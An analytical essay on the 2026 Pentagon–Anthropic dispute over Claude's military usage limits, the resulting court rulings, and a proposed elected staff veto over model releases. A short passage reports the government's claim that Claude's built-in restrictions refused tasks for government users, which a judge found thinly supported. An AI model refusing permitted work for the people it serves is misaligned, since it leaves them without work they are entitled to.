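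### From a contract clause to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these two limits.

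In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

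Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies.

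Hegseth warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. An Anthropic executive described this threat in an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute in court. The government never carried it out, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act could force a lab to drop its conditions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that this threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while Hegseth's other threat treated it as a danger.

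Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor or supplier could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, but negotiations continued. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei by email that "we are very close here", two days after writing a memo in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

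### What a designation does to a firm

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, found only one publicly reported case in which either law had been used before.

| | Law of 2010 (section 3252) | Law of 2018 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
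| What the government can do | Exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Exclude a supplier from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracted work for that agency |
| Which court heard the case | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

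The designation under the 2018 law has applied since March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in a war. The designation stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported, but neither law allowed Hegseth's wider ban on all business with Anthropic.

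In practice, the harm extends beyond what the ban legally covers. Suppose an engineering company has one Pentagon project and nine civilian ones. It can lawfully keep using Claude on the civilian projects, but it would have to prove that no engineer used Claude on the Pentagon one, so it might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

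Customers had already reacted in March. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so by Anthropic's estimate the measures would have cost it at least 20 times as much as losing the Pentagon's business.

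That estimate assumed that all the measures would stay in force, but on 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the designation under the 2010 law. The government later pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then, but the reported growth does suggest that a lab can survive such pressure if a court steps in quickly.

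The government also wanted Anthropic's technology. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. Being hard to replace may have protected Anthropic nearly as well as the law did.

### Two courts, two explanations

Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had written in his memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while the government praised its work and gave it a high security clearance. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers,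 but ruled that it could not blacklist a company for criticising it.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its views on AI regulation. On that reading, the case did not involve free speech, and the main question was whether the refusal created a "supply chain risk" under the 2018 law.

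The law defines this as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind, but the majority read the words more broadly. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that manipulating a product can mean simply controlling it skilfully, and denying a function can mean simply declining to allow it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so on this reading good intentions make no difference.

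Anthropic replied that it could not access a model the Pentagon was already running. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute with Anthropic had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The dispute was over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January.

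The evidence for these worries was thin in places. Lin found that the one refusal the government kept citing involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. The Pentagon also tests each new version of Claude before using it.

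Katsas's point about new versions is harder to dismiss, because testing might not reveal everything a developer has trained into a model. But it applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other labs because it had openly refused something, so the majority's reasoning counts most against labs that are willing to refuse.

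Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers subversion by deceit, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being labelled a threat. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

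On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, and a group of Catholic theologians. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the majority's reading stands, and it matters to every lab because no other appeals court hears challenges under the 2018 law.

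### If employees held the veto

The majority's reasoning would apply directly if Anthropic had an elected committee of nine that could forbid particular uses of Claude. The law refers to "any person", so it would not matter whether engineers or the chief executive had blocked the use, or why. The government would exclude the whole company, including the staff who had voted to allow the use.

A committee might even look riskier to the Pentagon than Amodei did. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Amodei's two limits had been in the contract from the start. A committee whose members changed every few years could add a third after any election, so an official who had reached a deal with the chief executive could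 not be sure it would last.

A veto over releases alone is probably less exposed. If the committee holds a new model back from everyone, the Pentagon has not yet received a product whose function anyone could deny. The veto is harder to defend when the military already uses an older version and is waiting for its replacement. The 2018 law also covers interference with a product's maintenance, and the Pentagon could argue that staff interfere with maintenance when they block the replacement. No court seems to have considered the question.

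A lab could reduce this risk by promising in its contracts to keep the current version running while the committee holds back the next. It could also limit the committee to applying a published safety standard, so that the Pentagon would know in advance what might cause a delay. Neither step would help much against officials who distrust the company. Lin noted that, by the government's own reasoning, accepting the clause in February would not have been enough for Anthropic to avoid the measures, because the Pentagon said the company might still have altered Claude in secret.

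The dispute also makes the prospects for a staff veto look better than they are. Anthropic's chief executive personally defended the limits, and he could offer the Pentagon a compromise, brief the press and pay for two lawsuits. A committee that opposed its own chief executive could do none of this. Many employees own shares, so management could turn them against the committee just by telling them that its vote had put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

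### The argument from democratic authority

The government's best argument is that voters choose the president and Congress and can remove them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic elected Amodei. This argument does not depend on how the 2018 law defines a risk. When Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", he was objecting to private control over a public power. Many people who support Anthropic's two limits would presumably object if another company used the same power to stop the army from defending an ally.

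Thayer (2026) makes a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and Thayer filed a brief for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier selling the military something it comes to depend on while keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be certain that it will work when they need it.

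For example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. If an officer facing an attack had to phone a company for permission, the arrangement would be hard to defend. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, the story shows why an offer of exceptions can worry a commander more than a flat prohibition, which the military can plan around.

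The argument also applies to elected staff. A committee chosen by a few thousand engineers is more democratic than a chief executive acting alone, but only from the engineers' point of view, because the public that lives with the consequences has no vote in either case.

Anthropic did not dispute the principle. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The company answered that deciding how to fight does not include deciding what others must sell. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the court that the government could just not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs. Ending the contract would have left the Pentagon free to use any other model for any lawful purpose and Anthropic free to refuse.

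That answer is convincing for a supplier that states its limits before the sale and helps the customer leave. It would be less convincing if only Anthropic could provide something the country urgently needed, because its refusal would then decide the matter for the whole country. In that case, Congress should decide what a lab must supply and on what terms. Elected authority includes Congress and its laws, and Henderson objected that Congress had never given the Secretary the power he used.

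The democratic argument is weaker against a veto over releases. Whether a model is safe enough to sell to the public is not a military decision, and companies routinely delay products that fail their tests. But a government that counts on having the most advanced model before its rivals may not see much difference.

### What rival labs and their employees did

Hegseth was right about other suppliers. On 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the military. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater", though as a rival he was not neutral. Google made a deal with the Pentagon in April. Several trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, but no rival lab did so in its own name.

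In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this with an open letter urging their companies to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. They wanted to stop each company from giving in for fear that the others would. A manager who expects the other labs to accept has little reason to hold out, even if the managers at all the labs would prefer to refuse together. A public list of signatures can weaken that expectation by showing managers that people at the other labs want to refuse too.

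The letter had little visible effect on the companies, since both signed deals within about two months. Staff pressure may have helped to get some safeguards into OpenAI's agreement, but there is no good evidence either way. The signatories had expressed a preference without saying what they would do if their employers ignored it. OpenAI's managers had only hours to weigh the letter against a contract that was ready to announce.

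Employees had slightly more influence in court. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among those who understood the technology best. She cited their brief when she found that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking out, something Anthropic had to show to prove retaliation. The government had not contested that point, so the brief probably did not change the result. OpenAI and Google employees filed a similar brief at the D.C. Circuit, but the majority ruled against Anthropic.

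A veto inside one lab can keep that lab's model out of a use its staff consider dangerous, but it cannot stop the customer from buying from another lab. Anthropic kept both its limits in 2026, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. Only people at several labs acting together could prevent this. If the engineers who adapt models for the military had refused the work at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the same time, the Pentagon would have had to accept some limits, use a weaker model or try to compel the whole industry. It would also have found it much harder to present one company as uniquely untrustworthy.

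Employees are in some ways better placed than their managers to organise a joint refusal, because rival companies that agree to refuse a customer together may be breaking antitrust law. But employees would need to do more than sign a statement, for instance by pledging to decline the same work once enough colleagues at the other labs had made the same pledge. The first people to sign would then not have to refuse alone, though they could still be dismissed, and British law, for example, does not protect a strike in support of another company's workers. A joint refusal also would not bind labs whose staff did not take part, so it would work only while the participating labs were clearly ahead of the rest.

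## What the cases share, and how a staff veto over releases would fare

Nobody has yet given the technical staff of an AI lab a veto over releases, so we have to judge how one would fare from cases that resemble it only partly. The table compares these cases on six questions.

| Case | Source of the right | What it covers | Who can trigger it | If someone ignores it | Who can replace the holders | Who controls the information |
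|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovak councils, 1968–69 | Government resolution and enterprise statutes | Choice of director; large investments | The council, by two-thirds for an investment | Protest; no known court | Employees on paper, the party in practice | Mostly management |
| German works councils | Statute | Monitoring technology, hours and other working conditions | The works council | A labour court can stop the employer | Employees | The employer, with a duty to disclose |
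| Swedish safety representatives | Statute | Immediate and serious danger at work | One representative | An inspector can prohibit the work | The local union or employees | The representative often sees the danger directly |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The nonprofit's control of the company | Who ran the company | A majority of directors | Staff and investors forced a reversal | The directors, who gave way under pressure | Management |
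| OpenAI's safety committee today | Conditions set by two attorneys general | Releases | The committee | The attorneys general could act | The nonprofit's board | Management |
| Anthropic's Trust | The company's charter | Most board seats; some risk reports | The trustees | The Trust can replace its directors | The trustees; perhaps a large majority of investors | Management, but trustees get full risk reports |
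| Google DeepMind's launch forum | Company policy | Model launches | The forum | Little that outsiders can see | Google | Management |
| Google DeepMind's union, if recognised | Statute | Bargaining on pay, hours and holidays | Members, through a strike ballot | Industrial action | Members | Google |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Contract | Two uses of Claude | The chief executive | Anthropic might never find out | Anthropic's board | The Pentagon |

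The German and Swedish vetoes both rest on statute, have a narrow scope and leave disputes to an outsider, so we can't tell which feature did most to preserve them. The arrangements that do cover releases belong to executives, directors or trustees, who mostly depend on management for information.

### How a veto is lost

The simplest way to defeat a veto is to rewrite the rule. The Czech government did this to the councils by administrative order in June 1969, and Anthropic loosened its conditions for pausing in February 2026. A charter is harder to change than a policy, but it can change quickly when the main shareholders agree. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked shareholders to approve a structure giving its founders control of most corporate matters. As loops notes, earlier versions of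 the charter required certain decisions to be approved by either 61 percent of the directors or the one director whom preferred shareholders elect. That requirement was gone by October 2026. These changes moved power from investors to founders, so they may have made costly safety decisions easier, but they show how much a lab's governance can change within a few months.

Opponents can also replace people without changing the rule. OpenAI's directors lost their seats this way in 2023. Employees had elected the members of the Czechoslovak councils, but the councils still collapsed when the party removed the local reformists who had protected them. A lab's committee might similarly depend on one sympathetic director or head of safety, in which case its opponents would only have to wait for that person to leave.

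Pressure from outside the firm makes a veto harder to use. Microsoft pressured OpenAI's board by offering jobs to the company's staff. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, but Anthropic kept its limits, so such pressure does not always succeed. It is most dangerous when it leads to the other two, as it did in Czechoslovakia after the invasion.

### How far the Czechoslovak analogy holds

The councils' rights rested on a government resolution and the goodwill of reformers, much as a staff veto at a lab might rest on a company policy and a friendly chief executive. This is the closest parallel between the two. The councils also consisted largely of technical people, whom employees had chosen for their competence, but that didn't protect them. As far as the histories record, officials cut the councils' powers without having to show that any council had made a bad decision.

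The comparison is weaker on ownership, because the Czechoslovak workers had two advantages that lab employees lack. The state already owned the factories, and Dolack argues that workers can win control far more easily when they do not have to fight private owners backed by the law. The ruling party also claimed to govern on the workers' behalf, which made it awkward to refuse them a say.

American company law lets a company separate control from ownership, which the councils' supporters could only argue for. Rudolf Slánský Jr. wrote in February 1969 that the dispute was about who exercised the owner's rights, not who owned the enterprises. At Anthropic, the Trust and the founders each already hold a special share that carries votes but no claim on profits. A lab could presumably create a similar share for an elected staff committee.

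The labs face nothing comparable to the Soviet occupation. The US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic, but the company could sue, win in one court and keep selling to most customers while the case continued in another. In a country with independent courts, a government would therefore probably find it harder to destroy a veto than the councils' collapse suggests.

Lab engineers can also change employers. After 1969 the Czechoslovak government forced reform-minded doctors, lawyers and professors into manual work, and it controlled most of the other jobs they might have taken. An engineer who lost a job over a veto could probably find another quite soon, which should make committee members braver. But the same freedom helped OpenAI's staff defeat their board, and it lets the most worried employees leave instead of staying to vote.

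The councils and a safety veto differ most in purpose. Reformers wanted the councils to improve management, and a better-run enterprise could have paid its employees more. To use a safety veto, employees would have to give up money to protect strangers, and the councils' history contains almost no evidence of whether people will do that.

Other Czechoslovak workers provide a little evidence that employees will act on matters well outside their own pay. Dolack reports that employees of a nitrogen factory in Ostrava called in April 1968 for workers' committees to defend press freedom, and that there may have been hundreds of such committees by June. After the invasion, some workers refused to keep making goods for the Soviet Union. These workers had much of the country behind them, but members of a lab's committee would have less support if they delayed a model that their colleagues were proud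 of.

Yugoslavia's councils may be a closer parallel to a pure veto. Dolack writes that workers there were content to let managers decide but kept the right to reject decisions they disliked. He means this as a criticism, but this modest role may partly explain why those councils lasted so much longer than Czechoslovakia's.

### A committee of 15

Under one design meant to address these weaknesses, a lab's technical staff would elect a committee of 15 colleagues by secret ballot. Each member would serve a single three-year term, with five seats up for election every year, so one angry campaign could not replace the whole committee.

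The committee can hold back any release, including one for the lab's own internal use, but only on grounds that the lab has published in advance. Three grounds would cover most cases:

- The model has reached a danger threshold without the safeguards the lab promised.
- The lab has not finished the required tests.
- The model has failed in a serious way that nobody can explain.

Members cannot consider pay, the share price or who the customers are. The veto would therefore not help the Google DeepMind employees who object to military contracts, but a broader veto would have many more opponents.

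Management must give the committee the full test results 14 days before a planned release. The 14 days start only when everything has arrived, so holding back a known result only delays the launch. Members can question the people who ran the tests and commission their own.

While committee members serve, the lab buys out their equity at a fixed price and cannot dismiss or reassign them without an outside arbiter's consent. The job protection continues for three years after they leave the committee. Like Swedish safety representatives, they are not liable for the cost of a delay.

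If enough members vote to hold a model, it stays locked and the case goes to the arbiter, a panel of three technical experts. The committee chooses one, management chooses another, and the two sides agree on the chair before any dispute arises. The panel has 21 days to lift the hold, confirm it until the lab fixes a particular fault, or set conditions. If the panel misses the deadline, a substitute whom both sides named in advance decides within a week. Without a substitute, management could gain by stalling if the hold lapsed at the deadline, and the committee could if the hold continued.

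### How many votes should stop a release

Suppose each member votes to block a release with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least $t$ of the 15 do so is:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{15}\binom{15}{k}p^k(1-p)^{15-k}$$

The formula adds the chances of getting exactly $t$ votes, $t+1$ votes, and so on up to 15. The probabilities below are invented, since nobody has measured how lab employees would vote. A member would vote to block a dangerous release with probability 0.6, or 0.3 under pressure from management, and would vote to block a safe one with probability 0.15.

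| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous release | The same, under pressure | Chance of stopping a safe release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 15 | 40% | 0.4% | Under 0.001% |
| 8 of 15 | 79% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 5 of 15 | 99% | 48% | 6% |

The Czechoslovak government required a two-thirds majority for a council to veto an investment, which is ten votes on a committee of 15. Under that rule the committee would miss most of the dangerous models even in calm conditions, and under pressure it would stop only about one in 270. If a veto needed only five votes, the committee would still stop nearly half of them under pressure.

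The low threshold also leads to more mistaken vetoes. Suppose a lab makes 20 releases a year and one of them is dangerous. If five votes were enough for a veto, the committee would almost always stop the dangerous release, but it would also stop an average of about 1.2 safe ones a year, so more than half of its vetoes would be mistakes. If a veto took eight votes, the committee would almost never stop a safe release, but it would miss about one dangerous release in five.

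With an arbiter, five votes are a reasonable threshold for a veto. A false alarm would delay a release by about three weeks, provided the arbiter recognised the mistake, whereas a dangerous release might be impossible to undo. Without an arbiter, five people could permanently overrule ten colleagues and the chief executive, which would be hard to defend.

These figures also hold only if members would vote the same way whatever the threshold. Some might block more freely because they knew the arbiter would check their decision. Others might hold back and hope that five colleagues would vote to block instead.

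### Why shared pressure breaks the arithmetic

Much of the committee's apparent reliability comes from assuming that its members vote independently. Under the same assumption, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But if voters share sources of information or follow the same leader, this benefit can shrink or reverse, as *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) points out.

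In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) uses a simple model of such influence, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with a certain probability and otherwise follows their own judgement. If the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of that probability.

Suppose the members copy the lab's head of testing half the time, which gives a correlation of 0.25. The head recognises a dangerous model with probability 0.6, just as they do. When the head sees the danger, each member's chance of voting to block rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the committee is almost certain to find five votes. When the head misses it, each member's chance falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The chance of a veto is therefore:

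0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.79

Each member is still right 60 percent of the time, but the committee now misses a dangerous model about 21 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when everyone voted independently. By the same calculation, the chance of a false alarm on a safe release rises from 6 to about 15 percent, because members also copy the leader's mistakes.

If the leader is a chief executive who always wants to launch, the table's "under pressure" column applies to every vote. A larger committee would do worse. If 150 members each had a 0.3 chance of voting to block and 50 votes were needed, the committee would stop a dangerous release only about a fifth of the time.

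The influence need not come from a person. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) gives the example of an advertising campaign that reaches many voters at once. Lab employees would read the same test report, watch the same share price and hear the same warnings about rivals. The committee could reduce this influence if members wrote down a first vote before talking to each other or to management, and if a few of them studied separate tests. But if no test reveals the fault, all 15 members will probably miss it.

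### A chief executive who rewrites the charter

Suppose the committee has held back two models in a year, and the chief executive asks the board to delete the veto from the charter. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board must propose such a change and the stockholders must approve it. Holders of a class of shares also vote separately on any change that would damage that class's special rights. If the veto were attached to a separate class of shares held by the committee, the committee could vote against deleting it.

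Anthropic's Trust already has a protection of this kind. In October 2026, loops read the charter to mean that nobody could convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent. The secret trust agreement may contain an exception to this. A staff committee would need the same protection without such an exception.

A chief executive who could not remove the veto would look for a way round it. The easiest would be to loosen the lab's published safety standard, because the committee can only apply the standard in force. The charter would therefore have to freeze the standard for any model already in training and let the committee refer later changes to the arbiter. It would also have to cover affiliates, or the lab could release the model through one.

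The design would be most vulnerable to a popular chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Staff votes could therefore remove a safeguard as well as add one. If a simple majority of employees could abolish the committee, a chief executive with the support Altman had in 2023 could get rid of it within days.

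Abolishing the veto should therefore also require a waiting period of several months and the agreement of someone with no financial stake in the release, such as a trustee. Opponents could still try to win the committee's seats, but they would need at least two annual elections to gain a majority, and at least three to leave the veto's supporters with fewer than the five votes needed to use it. With those protections, the veto would probably survive an angry chief executive's attempt to abolish it, but not several years of determined hiring and campaigning.

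### Investors who threaten funding

Investors have less power over a lab that already has plenty of money. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale in November 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Even on the generous assumption that a new model would have raised revenue by 20 percent from its first day, a three-week hold would cost about $0.8 billion, less than 1 percent of what the company had just raised.

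A six-month hold would be much harder to bear. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, which it can hardly pay unless its revenue keeps growing. Some of its funding may also depend directly on sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Google could tie $30 billion to revenue targets. According to Zinner, $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained after the share sale. Under terms like these, if a delay causes the lab to miss a target, it may lose the money automatically, without any investor having to make a threat.

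A supplier can also have several ways to put pressure on a lab without holding a vote on its board. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November.

The directors would have some legal protection if they accepted a costly delay, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors, by contrast, could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer merely because they distrusted him with the platform. But the publicly traded public benefit corporations the article names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the same reporter that the real test comes when the public benefit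 becomes costly.

Investors would probably do best to work through the staff, as in 2023, because only the committee's members have protected terms. After a long hold and a fall in the share price, candidates who promised fewer delays might win the next five seats. The veto would probably survive a dispute over a delay of a few weeks. In a dispute that threatened the lab's growth, members might avoid using it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they simply had no objections.

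### A government order

A charter cannot override a valid law. If the government ordered a lab to deliver a model under the Defense Production Act and the courts upheld the order, the committee would have to give way. It could still demand the order in writing and send its objections to Congress, so officials could not later claim nobody had warned them. These steps might make a minister or general hesitate, but they would not stop the delivery.

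The design would be more useful before a threat became an order. The published grounds would ease some of the Pentagon's worry about new limits, and officials would know when to expect a ruling. The arbiter could include people with security clearances and rule within days in an emergency. But the Pentagon might still designate the lab a supply-chain risk if the lab's staff held back a replacement for a model the military was using.

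The government could also influence the vote by refusing security clearances to committee members it distrusted. If some of the evidence were classified, those members would have to vote without seeing it. The committee could reduce this influence by basing its decisions on the lab's own unclassified tests, although these might miss a danger that appears only in military use.

Another lab could also supply a similar model. The staff letter of February 2026 did not prevent this, although TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* counted almost a thousand signatures. Elected committees at all the labs would have more power than people signing a letter, because they could hold models back under the same published standard. But they could do this only if the models were unsafe for every customer, and a government set on having one would then turn to the courts or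 Congress. Of the three opponents, the state is the most likely to defeat this design.

### Regulators, trusts and board seats

An outside regulator could not be dismissed by a chief executive, and it could bind every lab at once, which would largely answer the argument that a careful lab only loses ground to a careless one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also looked to the government, not to a veto of their own. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as meaning the company will not pace itself alone.

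Ferreras doubts that regulators can keep up, because people inside the industry learn about new systems earlier and in more detail. By the time officials have understood a system and written rules for it, the companies have moved on, and the rules may stifle useful work or reflect what the companies wanted. This objection is stronger against detailed rules than against a regulator that inspects finished models and can question the engineers who tested them. The Pentagon dispute also raises the worry that a government may want a model too badly to judge it fairly.

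A trust is better placed to resist investors, because its trustees are not elected by people who own shares. But the trustees see less than the staff do, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Trust looks suited to corporate governance, not AI safety. A staff committee could help such a trust by warning it about a dangerous model before the release.

If employees had seats on the board, as they do at most large German companies, the shareholders' side could still win the vote. Ferreras's second chamber would avoid this because it could veto strategy. It would also elect top management jointly with the investors' representatives.

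Ferreras argues for this chamber on the grounds that people developing AI keep revising both what they want to build and how. A committee that votes only on finished models might therefore object too late, after the lab has spent billions of dollars on something it should never have trained. This is a good criticism of the 15-member design. But a chamber with power over all strategy could trade its consent to a release for higher pay. At OpenAI in 2023, it would also have given the staff a lawful way to reject any chief executive except Altman.

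In *Are Bicameral Firms Preferable to Codetermination or Worker Cooperatives?* (2024), Ferretti and Gosseries argue that a two-chamber firm does little to reduce domination or improve deliberation. They add that it may pay more for capital, spend more on reaching decisions and find it harder to keep its managers in check. They do not make the same criticism of a third possible benefit, employees' knowledge, which matters most for a safety veto. Investors would probably also charge less for accepting a veto limited to three published grounds than for giving up half their control over strategy.

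A law could combine the staff's knowledge with a regulator's authority. For instance, if five members of an elected committee objected to a release, the regulator would have to inspect the model before the lab could go ahead. The staff would give up the final decision, so opponents would have less reason to pressure them. The regulator would learn of the danger from people who had seen the tests, and the rule would also apply to less careful rival labs.
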